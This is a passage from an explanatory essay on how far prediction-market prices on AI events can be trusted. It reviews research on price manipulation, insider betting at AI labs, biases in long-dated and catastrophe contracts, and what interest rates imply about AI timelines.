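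The date of the last genuine trade matters too. Fan and colleagues used a contract's price only if the contract had traded within the previous three days. An AI contract can go weeks without a trade, and a price from before a major model release doesn't take that release into account.

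## Can interested parties or insiders distort an AI market?

Anyone who wants the public to believe a particular forecast can distort the price of an AI contract if a few hundred dollars is enough to move it. This differs from wash trading, which inflates volume but may leave the price unchanged. Insiders' trades, by contrast, push the price towards the truth, but insiders win money from everyone else, who may then stop trading.

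### Why manipulation could make prices more accurate

A manipulator who pushes a price above the true probability pays more for shares than they are worth. Whoever sells those shares profits on average, so manipulation gives other people a reason to find out the true probability. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this argument. The manipulator in the model wants money but also wants the price near a target, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap.

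In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders do not know the manipulator's target price. If they expect manipulators to want a high price on average, they allow for it, so the average target has no effect. They cannot allow for the part of the target they fail to predict, which acts like random trading. Hanson and Oprea found that more of this randomness can make prices more accurate on average.

In a standard model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, one informed trader hides among people who trade at random, and market makers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The informed trader's expected profit is *σs*/2, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the random orders and *s* is the standard deviation of the contract's value before trading. If random trading doubles, the informed trader can bet and earn twice as much, but the final price is no more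 accurate. Accuracy improves only if the extra profit leads people to do more research or join the market.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects real-money markets to become more accurate as more wealthy groups are known to want to manipulate them, provided that nearly anyone can trade. AI contracts often fail this condition because lab employees are not allowed to bet on what they know.

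The model also depends on traders having plenty of money and tolerating risk. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, an early draft (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, so they keep betting against a wrong price as long as they expect to profit on average. Real traders stop sooner because they run out of money or get nervous.

### What a manipulator can expect to lose

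The market-maker formula from the discussion of thin trading gives the size of the subsidy. Raising the price from *p* to *q* costs *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), where *b* sets the liquidity. The buyer receives *b* ln(*q*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *q*))) shares. If *p* is the true probability, each share is worth *p* on average. Subtracting the shares' value from their cost gives the expected loss:

*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

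The term in square brackets is the relative entropy of the two probabilities, a standard measure of how badly *q* describes an event whose true probability is *p*. The same formula applies when a trader pushes the price down.

| True probability | Pushed to | Expected loss if *b* is $100 | Expected loss if *b* is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | $0.50 | $50 |
| 50% | 60% | $2 | $204 |
| 50% | 90% | $51 | $5,108 |
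| 2% | 10% | $5 | $513 |

Moving the price from a true 50% to 90% therefore costs about 0.51*b*, which is very little in a thin market. Small pushes cost even less, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the price moves. The last row is the most worrying for AI policy. Someone could make a catastrophe look five times as likely in the small market for an expected loss of $5.

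Traders who move the price back earn, on average, what the manipulator loses. In the small market, they would share $51 for correcting a 40-point error and 50 cents for correcting a five-point one. If they correct the price, the manipulator has to pay again to distort it, so pushing it back to 90% ten times would cost another $510 in the small market and about $51,000 in the large one.

An order book gives similar results. In the earlier example, a buyer spent $329 on 900 shares and moved the midpoint from 30% to 38%. If the true chance was 30%, those shares were worth $270 on average, so the buyer's expected loss was $59.

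### Tests at racetracks and in laboratories

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer made bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so the bets visibly moved the odds until he cancelled them. Camerer compared each horse with a similar one he had not bet on. Other bettors showed a slight tendency to follow his money, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Apparently, only some bettors took the bets as a sign of inside knowledge.

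In a laboratory, researchers know an asset's true value, so they can test whether manipulators keep the price from reflecting it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes, in its literature review, a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter. An asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out its value. Some traders also got a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way this would bias the price and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

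In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could watch the market but not trade, much like a policymaker reading prices. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two-thirds of the time. Manipulators earned a bonus based on how many observers guessed the value the manipulators had been told to promote. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

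In both experiments, manipulators also bore their own trading losses, which limited how much they tried to move the price. Deck and colleagues removed that limit by giving manipulators plenty of money and paying them only for observers' mistakes. These manipulators, who also knew the asset's true value, made the price uninformative and misled the observers. However, they mainly affected completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative.

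This is a single experiment with one session per condition, and Deck and colleagues designed it to favour the manipulators. But a company raising billions of dollars is more like these manipulators than like a student risking part of a bonus, because a $50,000 trading loss would hardly matter to it. Anyone who suspects manipulation should therefore look at the whole order book, not only the latest trade.

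### Attempts to move election prices

The best evidence on manipulation of real-money markets comes from elections. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines attempts over more than a century. On 15 October 2004, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on the exchange TradeSports. The exchange confirmed that a single investor had caused the fall. Three minutes after the attack ended, its effect was no longer statistically detectable. The effect of a 13-point fall the month before took about 45 minutes to fade.

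The October attack used only about $20,000 but still received wide press coverage, when a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. A manipulator who wants a headline about AI needs the price to stay wrong only until a journalist sees it.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party politicians openly bet on their own candidates and newspapers printed the odds. Prices there returned close to their earlier level within days of an attempt to manipulate them. In 2000 the two economists tried to move prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with random trades that made up about 2% of the volume. Prices typically recovered within a few hours.

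A trader on the exchange Intrade had more success at distorting prices in 2012. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, traced an account that bet only on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost $6.9 million. On election day, it placed huge standing offers that kept Romney's price near 30% and Obama's near 70%, while Obama's price on Betfair, a larger exchange, was rising as results came in. The Intrade trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep prices at those levels. When the trader paused at about 9 p.m., Obama's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

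Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was probably trying to help Romney's fundraising, morale or turnout, but they inferred this from the trades and cannot prove it. The trader might simply have believed Romney would win. However, someone betting on that belief could consistently have bought Romney contracts for less on Betfair, though Americans found Betfair harder to use.

The episode shows how Hanson and Oprea's argument can fail even in a busy market. Many people could see that Intrade's price was wrong, but clearing the trader's offers would have required more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer money to the exchange quickly enough. Comparing prices across exchanges exposed the error, but that check is harder for AI because many contracts exist on only one exchange and similar contracts can be worded differently.

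### Randomised trades on Manifold

The evidence most relevant to AI comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 Manifold markets, many of them on AI. They raised the price by five percentage points in a random third, lowered it by five points in another third and left the rest alone. They excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

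The pushes created a ten-point gap between the first two groups. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. By comparison, the effect of Camerer's racetrack bets vanished within about 20 minutes. Because Rasooly and Rozzi assigned the pushes at random, news about the questions is very unlikely to explain the gap.

They also measured which markets recovered fastest. The table shows how much of the ten-point gap was left after a week, in percentage points:

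| Feature of the market | Markets with the feature | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total volume above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Recent trading made the clearest difference, while the difference for total volume could easily be due to chance. A forecast on Metaculus probably helped because it gave traders something to compare the price with. A published benchmark trend might do the same for an AI contract.

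Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders dislike risk, have limited money and disagree with each other. After someone pushes the price, each trader bets a little against the new price and then stops, because a larger bet would be too risky. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the price settled after reversing only about 40% of a five-point push. The push lasts longer if traders treat the price as evidence and move their beliefs towards it, and it never fades if they adopt the price as their belief.

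A second experiment used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price by four points, which cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. The initial gap of eight points shrank substantially over the next six days but did not close. Manipulation therefore still affected prices when real money was at stake, though the sample was too small to show whether real money made the markets recover faster.

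These results need not contradict Rhode and Strumpf's. A 44-point crash in a presidential market is obviously suspicious, and polls give traders a good idea of where the price should be. A five-point rise in an AI market with 27 traders, the average number in the main experiment, looks like an honest trade. Most AI contracts probably fall between these cases, and the smaller ones resemble Manifold's markets.

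On average, the markets in the main experiment were still almost four points off after a week. A strategist should therefore give little weight to a difference of that size in a small AI market, because it could be the lingering effect of a two-dollar bet. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that resolved after 2025 and thought very long ones might be easier to manipulate. They also made only one trade per market, but a determined manipulator could make many.

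### Who might gain from moving an AI price?

Profit on other investments may be the simplest motive for distorting an AI market. Suppose an investor has bet $10 million on a fall in chip shares, and those shares drop by 0.1% because of a frightening AI price, such as October's 40% chance of Anthropic pausing its training. The investor gains $10,000, almost twice the expected cost of moving the price from an accurate 50% to 90% when *b* is $10,000. It is unknown whether shares would react at all. The 2012 Romney trader could not have profited this way because share prices had little connection with that election.

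Companies might want to look like the leader before they raise money or sell shares. But contracts on which company has the best model are a poor target for manipulation, because the public leaderboard gives traders an independent check. A company could more easily affect a contract on its chance of reaching AGI, because traders have no such check there.

A campaign group that wants strict regulation might push up the price of a contract on an AI disaster, while an industry group might push it down. Both could tell themselves that the market was wrong anyway. They would have more reason to manipulate the price if a government tied a policy to it.

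There appears to be no documented case of a company, investor or campaigner manipulating the price of an AI contract. The closest evidence is Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which showed that outsiders can manipulate prices for almost nothing. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a few small purchases would be hard to notice and harder to connect with a motive.

People can also be too quick to suspect manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal report about a mysterious $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump that moved a prediction market. Trump then won. A large, one-sided bet can come from someone trying to mislead people, someone sincere, or someone who knows more than everyone else, and observers cannot tell which from the price alone.

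### Interfering with the outcome

A bettor can also profit by changing the event or how people measure it. This is a particular concern for AI because many contracts depend on a decision by a few people. A lab's managers choose when to release a model. Whoever approves OpenAI's press releases can decide whether to include the term "AGI", and including it would settle the contracts on whether OpenAI announces AGI.

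Under the market-maker formula, someone who can guarantee an event that trades at price *p* can earn up to *b* ln(1/*p*). Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI traded at 12 cents in June. At that price, the maximum is about $212 if *b* is $100 and $21,200 if *b* is $10,000. More liquidity (a higher *b*) therefore makes it more expensive to manipulate a price but more profitable to fix an outcome. These sums are currently far too small to influence a major company's plans, though they could tempt an individual employee.

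Outsiders can also distort leaderboards that rely on users' votes. A bettor who could work out which answers came from one company's model could vote for it or recruit others to do so. They couldn't do this on a benchmark with set tasks, such as LiveBench. Disputed rulings on Polymarket create another opportunity for distortion, because holders of UMA's token can vote on the answer and may also have bet on it.

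There seems to be no proven case of bettors fixing the result of an AI contract. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) reports that Kalshi has sanctioned a political candidate who bet on his own race. Exchanges have reason to forbid such bets because a candidate knows more than most bettors and can also lose on purpose.

Tampering of this kind can leave the price looking accurate. If traders learn that someone is buying votes for a model, they will correctly bet on that model to finish first, and the forecast will get a good Brier score. But a strategist who wants to know which model is better will no longer be able to learn that from the forecast.

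### Insiders at AI companies

Evidence of insider trading on AI contracts is much stronger than evidence of manipulation. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an unnamed employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket (summarised in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, also found 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI's plans, including the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. The most striking bets were on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser in 2025. In the 40 hours before the public announcement, traders opened 13 new wallets and bet a total of $309,486, an average of about $23,800 per wallet.

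The release of GPT-5.2 raised similar suspicions. A few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI did so on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as The Information reported.

These patterns do not prove that the bettors were insiders. Many people bet on OpenAI's releases, so anyone who searches the records for well-timed winners will find some who were lucky. Thirteen new wallets making large bets on one date are hard to attribute to luck, but they could all belong to one person, who might have heard a rumour without working at OpenAI. The dismissal is better evidence because it followed an internal investigation.

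The largest public case of alleged insider betting at an AI company concerned Google searches rather than AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, alleging that he used confidential search data to bet on who would be the most-searched person of 2025. He allegedly staked $2.7 million and made $1.2 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A Google engineer is facing federal charges*). One of his bets was on a singer whose implied probability was close to zero.

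Google said that the data was marketing material that all its employees could access through a tool. This suggests that a release date would be hard to keep secret from everyone who might bet on it. A launch involves engineers, testers, marketing staff and outside partners, and any of them could know enough to trade.

### Do insiders improve the price?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, makes Hayek's argument in defense of informed bettors. According to Gizmodo, he told Axios that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

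Bartlett and O'Hara describe a case in which inside information made a market price more accurate. Jeff Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's Super Bowl plans at a student party in early 2026, and members of his fraternity bet that Bezos would not attend. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and the contract resolved to No. The people who had sold No to the students lost money.

Those losses are the main argument against insiders. Suppose an event is 50% likely as far as the public knows, and a fraction *α* of orders come from insiders who know the outcome. The rest come from people who buy or sell at random with equal probability. A market maker selling a Yes share has to allow for the chance that the buyer is an insider. The event happens with probability (1 + *α*)/2 when someone buys Yes and (1 − *α*)/2 when someone sells it. To break even, the market maker has to sell Yes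 shares at the first figure and buy them at the second, so the spread equals *α*.

If insiders place 10% of orders, the market maker buys at 45 cents and sells at 55. An outside researcher who has worked out that the true chance is 53% can't profit at either price, so she doesn't trade. If insiders place 30%, the prices are 35 and 65 cents, and hardly anyone without inside knowledge has a reason to trade. The price will jump when an insider arrives, but until then it reflects little of what outsiders know. Bartlett and O'Hara discuss a theory by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which enough insider trading makes a bookmaker withdraw and the market close.

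Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether insiders have this effect on Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades in 478,167 contracts. They compared contracts on a particular company or person, where a few people may know the answer, with contracts on broad subjects such as inflation or share indices. Trades in the first group moved prices more, as they would if more of the traders were informed, whether through inside knowledge or good research. Yet spreads in that group were only modestly wider, and traders whose standing offers others accepted earned 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in the second group.

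Sellers stayed in the market because they made enough from overly optimistic buyers to cover what they lost to informed traders. People who bought Yes in contracts on a company or person paid too much at every price level, not just for longshots, and the sellers won on 63.4% of contracts.

Contracts on AI releases may work in the same way. They concern a single company and attract enthusiasts who want the next model to arrive soon. A contract on whether a model will fail an obscure safety test also has insiders but attracts few enthusiasts, so market makers would have less reason to stay. Insiders are therefore more likely to drive market makers out of the markets that interest safety researchers than out of those that interest enthusiasts.

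Bartlett and O'Hara also found that when most of the trading in a contract about a company or person went in one direction, at prices between 30 and 70 cents, the contract resolved that way significantly more often. They found no such link in contracts on broad subjects. Qin and Yang, by contrast, found that runs of large trades on Polymarket did no better than average, perhaps because those trades covered every subject. Steady buying without public news might be a warning sign in a contract on a lab's next release.

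### Release dates and timelines

Insiders know much more about some AI questions than about others. An employee may know next week's launch date for certain and have a good idea of how an unreleased model scores on a benchmark, but nobody at a lab knows when AGI will arrive. Employees have seen newer systems than the public has, which should help them forecast the next few months. They can still disagree about the next decade as much as anyone.

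Even on release dates, insiders' information may reach the market too late to be useful. The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared in the 40 hours before its launch. A government body that needs several weeks to prepare safety tests would have gained nothing from the resulting price. Insiders have good reason to wait, because plans can change and a late bet ties up money for less time.

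A record of accurate prices just before releases could therefore mislead strategists. If the prices were accurate because insiders were trading, the record is not evidence of how well the same exchange predicts events that no insider can foresee. Anyone who scores AI contracts should score prices from the last few days separately from those a month or more ahead.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI forbids employees from using its confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets. Google called the engineer's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave. The Information reported that more companies were extending their rules on share trading to cover prediction markets.

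Kalshi prohibits insider trading, and in February 2026 it announced that it had banned two people, one of them a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast. Polymarket has moved towards the same position. Its chief executive once said that people having an edge was a good thing, but after the Google engineer's arrest a spokesperson told Fortune that Polymarket was the only prediction platform whose cooperation had led to US insider trading charges.

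In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets. But the courts have not yet settled how far federal law applies. Prosecutors treat the contracts as swaps, a type of derivative under the Commodity Exchange Act. On 2 September, the Google engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that his bets were ordinary gambling.

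According to Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), the defense also argues that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich and used an exchange run from Panama, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. The legal scholar Todd Phillips expects the Supreme Court to face the question of whether such contracts are swaps, because states that are suing prediction markets also raise it.

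A second case may produce an answer sooner. In April, prosecutors charged a US special forces soldier with making more than $400,000 by using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the soldier had helped plan the operation. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the case is due to go to trial in New York with the swap question still open.

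If the defendants win that argument, insiders at AI labs who bet will still risk losing their jobs and perhaps facing other charges, such as wire fraud. They will also still have a reason to bet on Polymarket's international exchange rather than on Kalshi, which verifies its users' identities. Polymarket's price may then move first when a release date leaks, so a sudden gap between the two exchanges could be worth investigating. If the prosecutors win and the penalties deter insiders, prices will probably become less accurate in the last days before a release, but more outsiders may be willing to trade in the months before it.

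## Can a market price AI events that are years away or catastrophic?

Traders have much less reason to bet on what AI will have done by 2036 than on next month's model release, because a ten-year contract ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. As a result, a price can stay badly wrong even when every trader knows it is wrong. If the event is a catastrophe, the winners' money may also buy very little, or they may not be alive to collect it.

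### The cost of tying up money

Suppose traders know that an event has a 3% chance of happening within ten years. They can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. If Yes trades at 30 cents, ten times what it should, a No share costs 70 cents and will be worth 97 cents on average when the contract resolves. But 70 cents invested at 4% grows to $1.04 in ten years, so even though the price is wrong by 27 points, a trader earns more by investing elsewhere than by buying No.

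Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out the general rule. Let *x* be the price, *p* the chance that a trader gives the event, and *b* the amount to which a dollar invested elsewhere would grow by the resolution date, which here is 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48. Buying Yes makes sense only if *p* is above *xb*, and buying No only if 1 − *p* is above (1 − *x*)*b*. The trader therefore has no reason to correct any price between these two:

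*p*/*b* and 1 − (1 − *p*)/*b*

In the example, they are 2.0% and 34.5%. The table shows how the range depends on the time left and on the return that traders want:

| Time to resolution | Traders want 4% a year | Traders want 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9% to 6.7% | 2.7% to 11.8% |
| 2 years | 2.8% to 10.3% | 2.5% to 19.8% |
| 5 years | 2.5% to 20.3% | 1.9% to 39.8% |
| 10 years | 2.0% to 34.5% | 1.2% to 62.6% |

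The range is 1 − 1/*b* wide, whatever the event's true chance. Nearly all of it lies above the true chance for an unlikely event and below it for a very likely one. For example, a ten-year contract on an event with a 97% chance could trade anywhere from 65.5% to 98%. Long contracts can therefore make unlikely AI disasters look too likely and near-certain advances look too doubtful, although the price could also match the true chance.

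### Interest on stakes

The obvious remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. In early December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250, though it can change the rate at any time. If traders could count on 3.5% for all ten years and the price didn't change, the range for the 3% event would shrink to between 2.8% and 9.3%. That would be a large improvement, but a price three times too high could still persist.

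Interest helps much less if traders want 10% a year. The top of their range falls only from 62.6% to 55.6%.

Polymarket offered a slightly higher rate, 4%, but only on contracts it selected. In March 2026 there were 13, on subjects such as the 2028 US presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none was about AI. People who bet on AI there earned nothing on their money while they waited.

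The same arithmetic applies to Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2030, which traded at 71% in June 2026, three and a half years before the deadline. With the interest Kalshi pays, traders who expect to wait until then and want a 4% annual return have a reason to trade unless their estimate is between about 70% and 72%. If they want 10%, they have no reason to trade at any estimate between 63% and 90%. Interest therefore makes the price much more precise if cautious savers set it, but not if professional bettors do.

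### Selling before the end

Selling before the ten years are up doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer faces the same cost for the years that remain. With one year left, the price of the 3% event cannot stay above 6.7 cents, so someone who buys No at 70 cents today can expect to sell it for at least 93 cents in nine years. That is a return of 3.2% a year, still below 4%.

Early resale narrows the range only if the trader expects other people to correct the price soon. If Yes falls from 30 to 20 cents within a year, a No share bought at 70 cents gains 14%. A scheduled event that will change many minds, such as the publication of a lab's safety tests, could give traders that confidence. Without one, a trader whose forecast is right could still wait years for others to agree.

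Resale can also distort prices, because it lets people bet on when other traders will need cash. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, whose price steadied at 3% soon after it opened. Buying No would have tied up money until the end of the year and earned less than a government bond. That gave traders little reason to push the price down, but it doesn't explain why anyone bought Yes.

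Neyman's explanation came from a friend who traded on Polymarket. Some people bought Yes shares because they expected No holders to sell cheaply later in the year to free up money for more exciting contracts. This had worked in the 2024 presidential election. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky traded at around 0.3%. On election day the price rose to about 1.5%, although her chances had not improved, because people who had bet against her there needed cash for other bets. Those who had bought at the lower price could sell for about five times what they paid.

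A leading Manifold trader who knew the largest Yes holders confirmed that this was part of the explanation, and said that Polymarket's rewards for posting offers were another part. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported that traders had put about $3.3 million into the contract by the end of the year.

A contract on an AI catastrophe could trade at 3% for the same reasons. A busy month for sports betting could then raise the price to 5% without any new evidence about AI.

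Exchanges make one Yes share and one No share cost a dollar together, although the pair will pay out that dollar only years later. One of Neyman's readers suggested letting the pair trade at its present value instead, which is about 68 cents for the ten-year contract. Yes would then cost 2.0 cents and No 65.5 cents, and dividing the Yes price by the sum of the two would give 3%.

### How biased were long contracts?

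Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 contracts, each lasting about a month or more, from the exchange Intrade, with over 500,000 trades between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In politics, they happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a contract expired, which fits Le's finding that Kalshi's prices are too close to 50% long before resolution.

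Their explanation is that waiting costs deter more of the traders who would push the price away from 50% than of those who would push it closer. Suppose a contract trades at 80 cents, and a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to $1.10 by the time it settles. Buying Yes makes sense only for someone who thinks the event is at least 88% likely, while buying No makes sense for anyone who thinks it is less than 78% likely. Many people who believe the price is a little too low therefore stay out, but most of those who believe it is too high still trade. As long as beliefs cluster in the usual way, the price falls towards 50%.

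The bias was large enough to profit from, at least on paper. In the later half of the data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it returned 9.55% on average. That would have been too low for someone who wanted 25% a year. The bias remained even though Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000.

Page and Clemen suggest that good bettors want a return far above bank interest. Someone who earns 2% on each trade makes over 10% in five trades, but can't make those trades with money tied up in one long contract. The people best able to correct a long-range AI forecast may therefore be the least willing to bet on it.

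The theory does not fit all the data. It implies that nobody should trade long-dated contracts at prices very near zero or a dollar, but people did, and those prices looked fairly accurate. Page and Clemen think these traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message. Traders may also have known more as the date approached, which would improve prices even if waiting cost them nothing.

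Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. The longest Intrade contract in the study lasted 649 days, so the data provide little direct evidence about contracts of five or ten years. The argument against trusting prices on those longer contracts depends mainly on the theory.

### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Some AI events would change how much traders value their winnings. Let *m*₁ be the value of an extra dollar to a trader if the event happens and *m*₀ its value if it doesn't. Someone who buys Yes at price *x* gains 1 − *x* dollars if the event happens and loses *x* dollars otherwise. A small bet is exactly fair to them when the expected gain in value equals the expected loss:

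*p* × *m*₁ × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *m*₀ × *x*

Solving for the price gives:

*x* = *p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

A contract's price equals the event's probability if a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. But if the event has a 10% chance and would make a dollar worth a fifth as much, the price is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9), or about 2%. This gap would remain even if every trader agreed on the 10% and the market had no waiting costs or manipulation.

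| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Price of an event with a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Five times as much | 36% |
| Twice as much | 18% |
| The same | 10% |
| Half | 5% |
| A fifth | 2% |
| A hundredth | 0.1% |
| Nothing | 0% |

A dollar could lose value because people become rich. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to someone who can consume five times as much. A dollar could also lose value because the trader might not survive to spend it. If the event would kill four traders in five, and the survivors could spend their winnings normally, *m*₁ would again be a fifth of *m*₀.

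Money can also be worth more to a trader if the event happens. A programmer who expects AI to take her job would need the winnings most if AI advanced quickly, so she might buy Yes shares as insurance even if she thinks they are overpriced. An Astral Codex Ten commenter from outside the United States also described betting as insurance, having bet on Donald Trump because they expected to be worse off if he won.

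For a contract on AGI, the effect could go in either direction. Employees who own shares in an AI company would be rich if AGI arrived, so they might buy No as insurance against it not arriving, while the programmer buys Yes. A price of 2% corresponds to a true chance of 9% if AGI would make money worth a fifth as much to the typical trader, but 0.4% if it would make money worth five times as much. Correcting the price with the formula requires knowing this ratio, which differs from trader to trader.

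The problem is therefore minor for contracts on benchmark scores or release dates, which hardly change anyone's finances, and most serious for contracts on economic upheaval or mass death. Unlike the cost of waiting, it doesn't shrink to nothing as the deadline approaches, because even a contract that resolves next week pays in money that may have lost its value.

The two effects can push the price in opposite directions. If the 10% event is ten years away and would make a dollar worth a fifth as much, and the market pays no interest on traders' stakes, traders have no reason to correct any price between about 1.5% and 34%, so the market would show the right price of 10% only by accident.

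### Extinction

For human extinction, *m*₁ is zero because nobody could collect on a Yes share. The formula therefore gives a price of zero whether the true chance is one in a million or one in two. A No share pays in every future in which its owner can spend the money.

In practice the price could be well above zero, because buying No ties up money. If traders want a return of 4% a year and the market has ten years to run, no one would bother to correct a price of up to 32%. The price would then depend on how much traders wanted their cash and what they expected to sell their shares for. It might rise after bad news, because traders could buy Yes hoping to resell it at a higher price as public fear grew. They would be betting on other people's fear, since Yes would pay nothing to whoever held it last.

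Crowd forecasting platforms avoid part of this problem because forecasters don't stake money. Someone who answers a Metaculus question about 2100 gives up no interest on their savings, and a future collapse of the dollar doesn't affect their score. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, a commenter who appears to be on Metaculus's staff says the site encourages people to state their true beliefs when a question, such as one about extinction, gives them an incentive to misreport.

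The forecasters still get their scores only if humanity survives. Someone who believes extinction is 10% likely and says so will then have a Brier score of 0.01 on the question, compared with a perfect score of zero for someone who says 0%. The penalty for honesty is tiny, so many people will probably be honest. But the score doesn't reward research either, and it can never show which forecasters judge extinction risk better.

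Contracts on lesser disasters are more useful. If an AI-assisted cyberattack caused $10 billion of damage, almost all traders could still spend their winnings, so the price of a contract on such an attack could be informative. To estimate the chance of extinction from that price, someone would still have to estimate how often an incident of that size leads to extinction.

### Reading AI timelines from interest rates

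Government bonds might avoid the problems of thin markets and long waits. Investors hold enormous sums in them, and a trader who correctly predicts a change in interest rates can profit when it happens, without waiting for the bonds to mature or for AGI to arrive. For example, if the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises from 4% to 5%, the bond's price immediately falls by about a quarter.

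Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers must offer more interest to persuade people to lend. A simple version of the theory gives the rate as:

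*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate, a change too large to overlook. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarises the paper as arguing that, if we believe the markets, AGI is not coming for some time.

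Interest rates are a far weaker signal of extinction risk than of explosive growth. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1.05% a year, so it would add only about one percentage point to interest rates. A change in inflation, government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. Moderate rates are therefore much better evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth than that they see little risk of extinction. Some people who fear extinction may also keep saving in case they survive.

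The argument about growth has weaknesses too. Marginal Revolution objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have plenty of them and an extra dollar would matter less. But if it created new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people might want to save a lot to afford them, and interest rates might not rise.

Economists also disagree about how closely rates follow growth in practice. In a June 2026 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

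AI could raise or lower interest rates, depending on the model. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that a race to build up wealth before AI takes over most work could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In a 2026 model by the same economist, AI progress can lower the rate on safe bonds because it moves wealth towards people who own risky assets and leaves those who buy safe bonds poorer.

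### Bond yields around model releases

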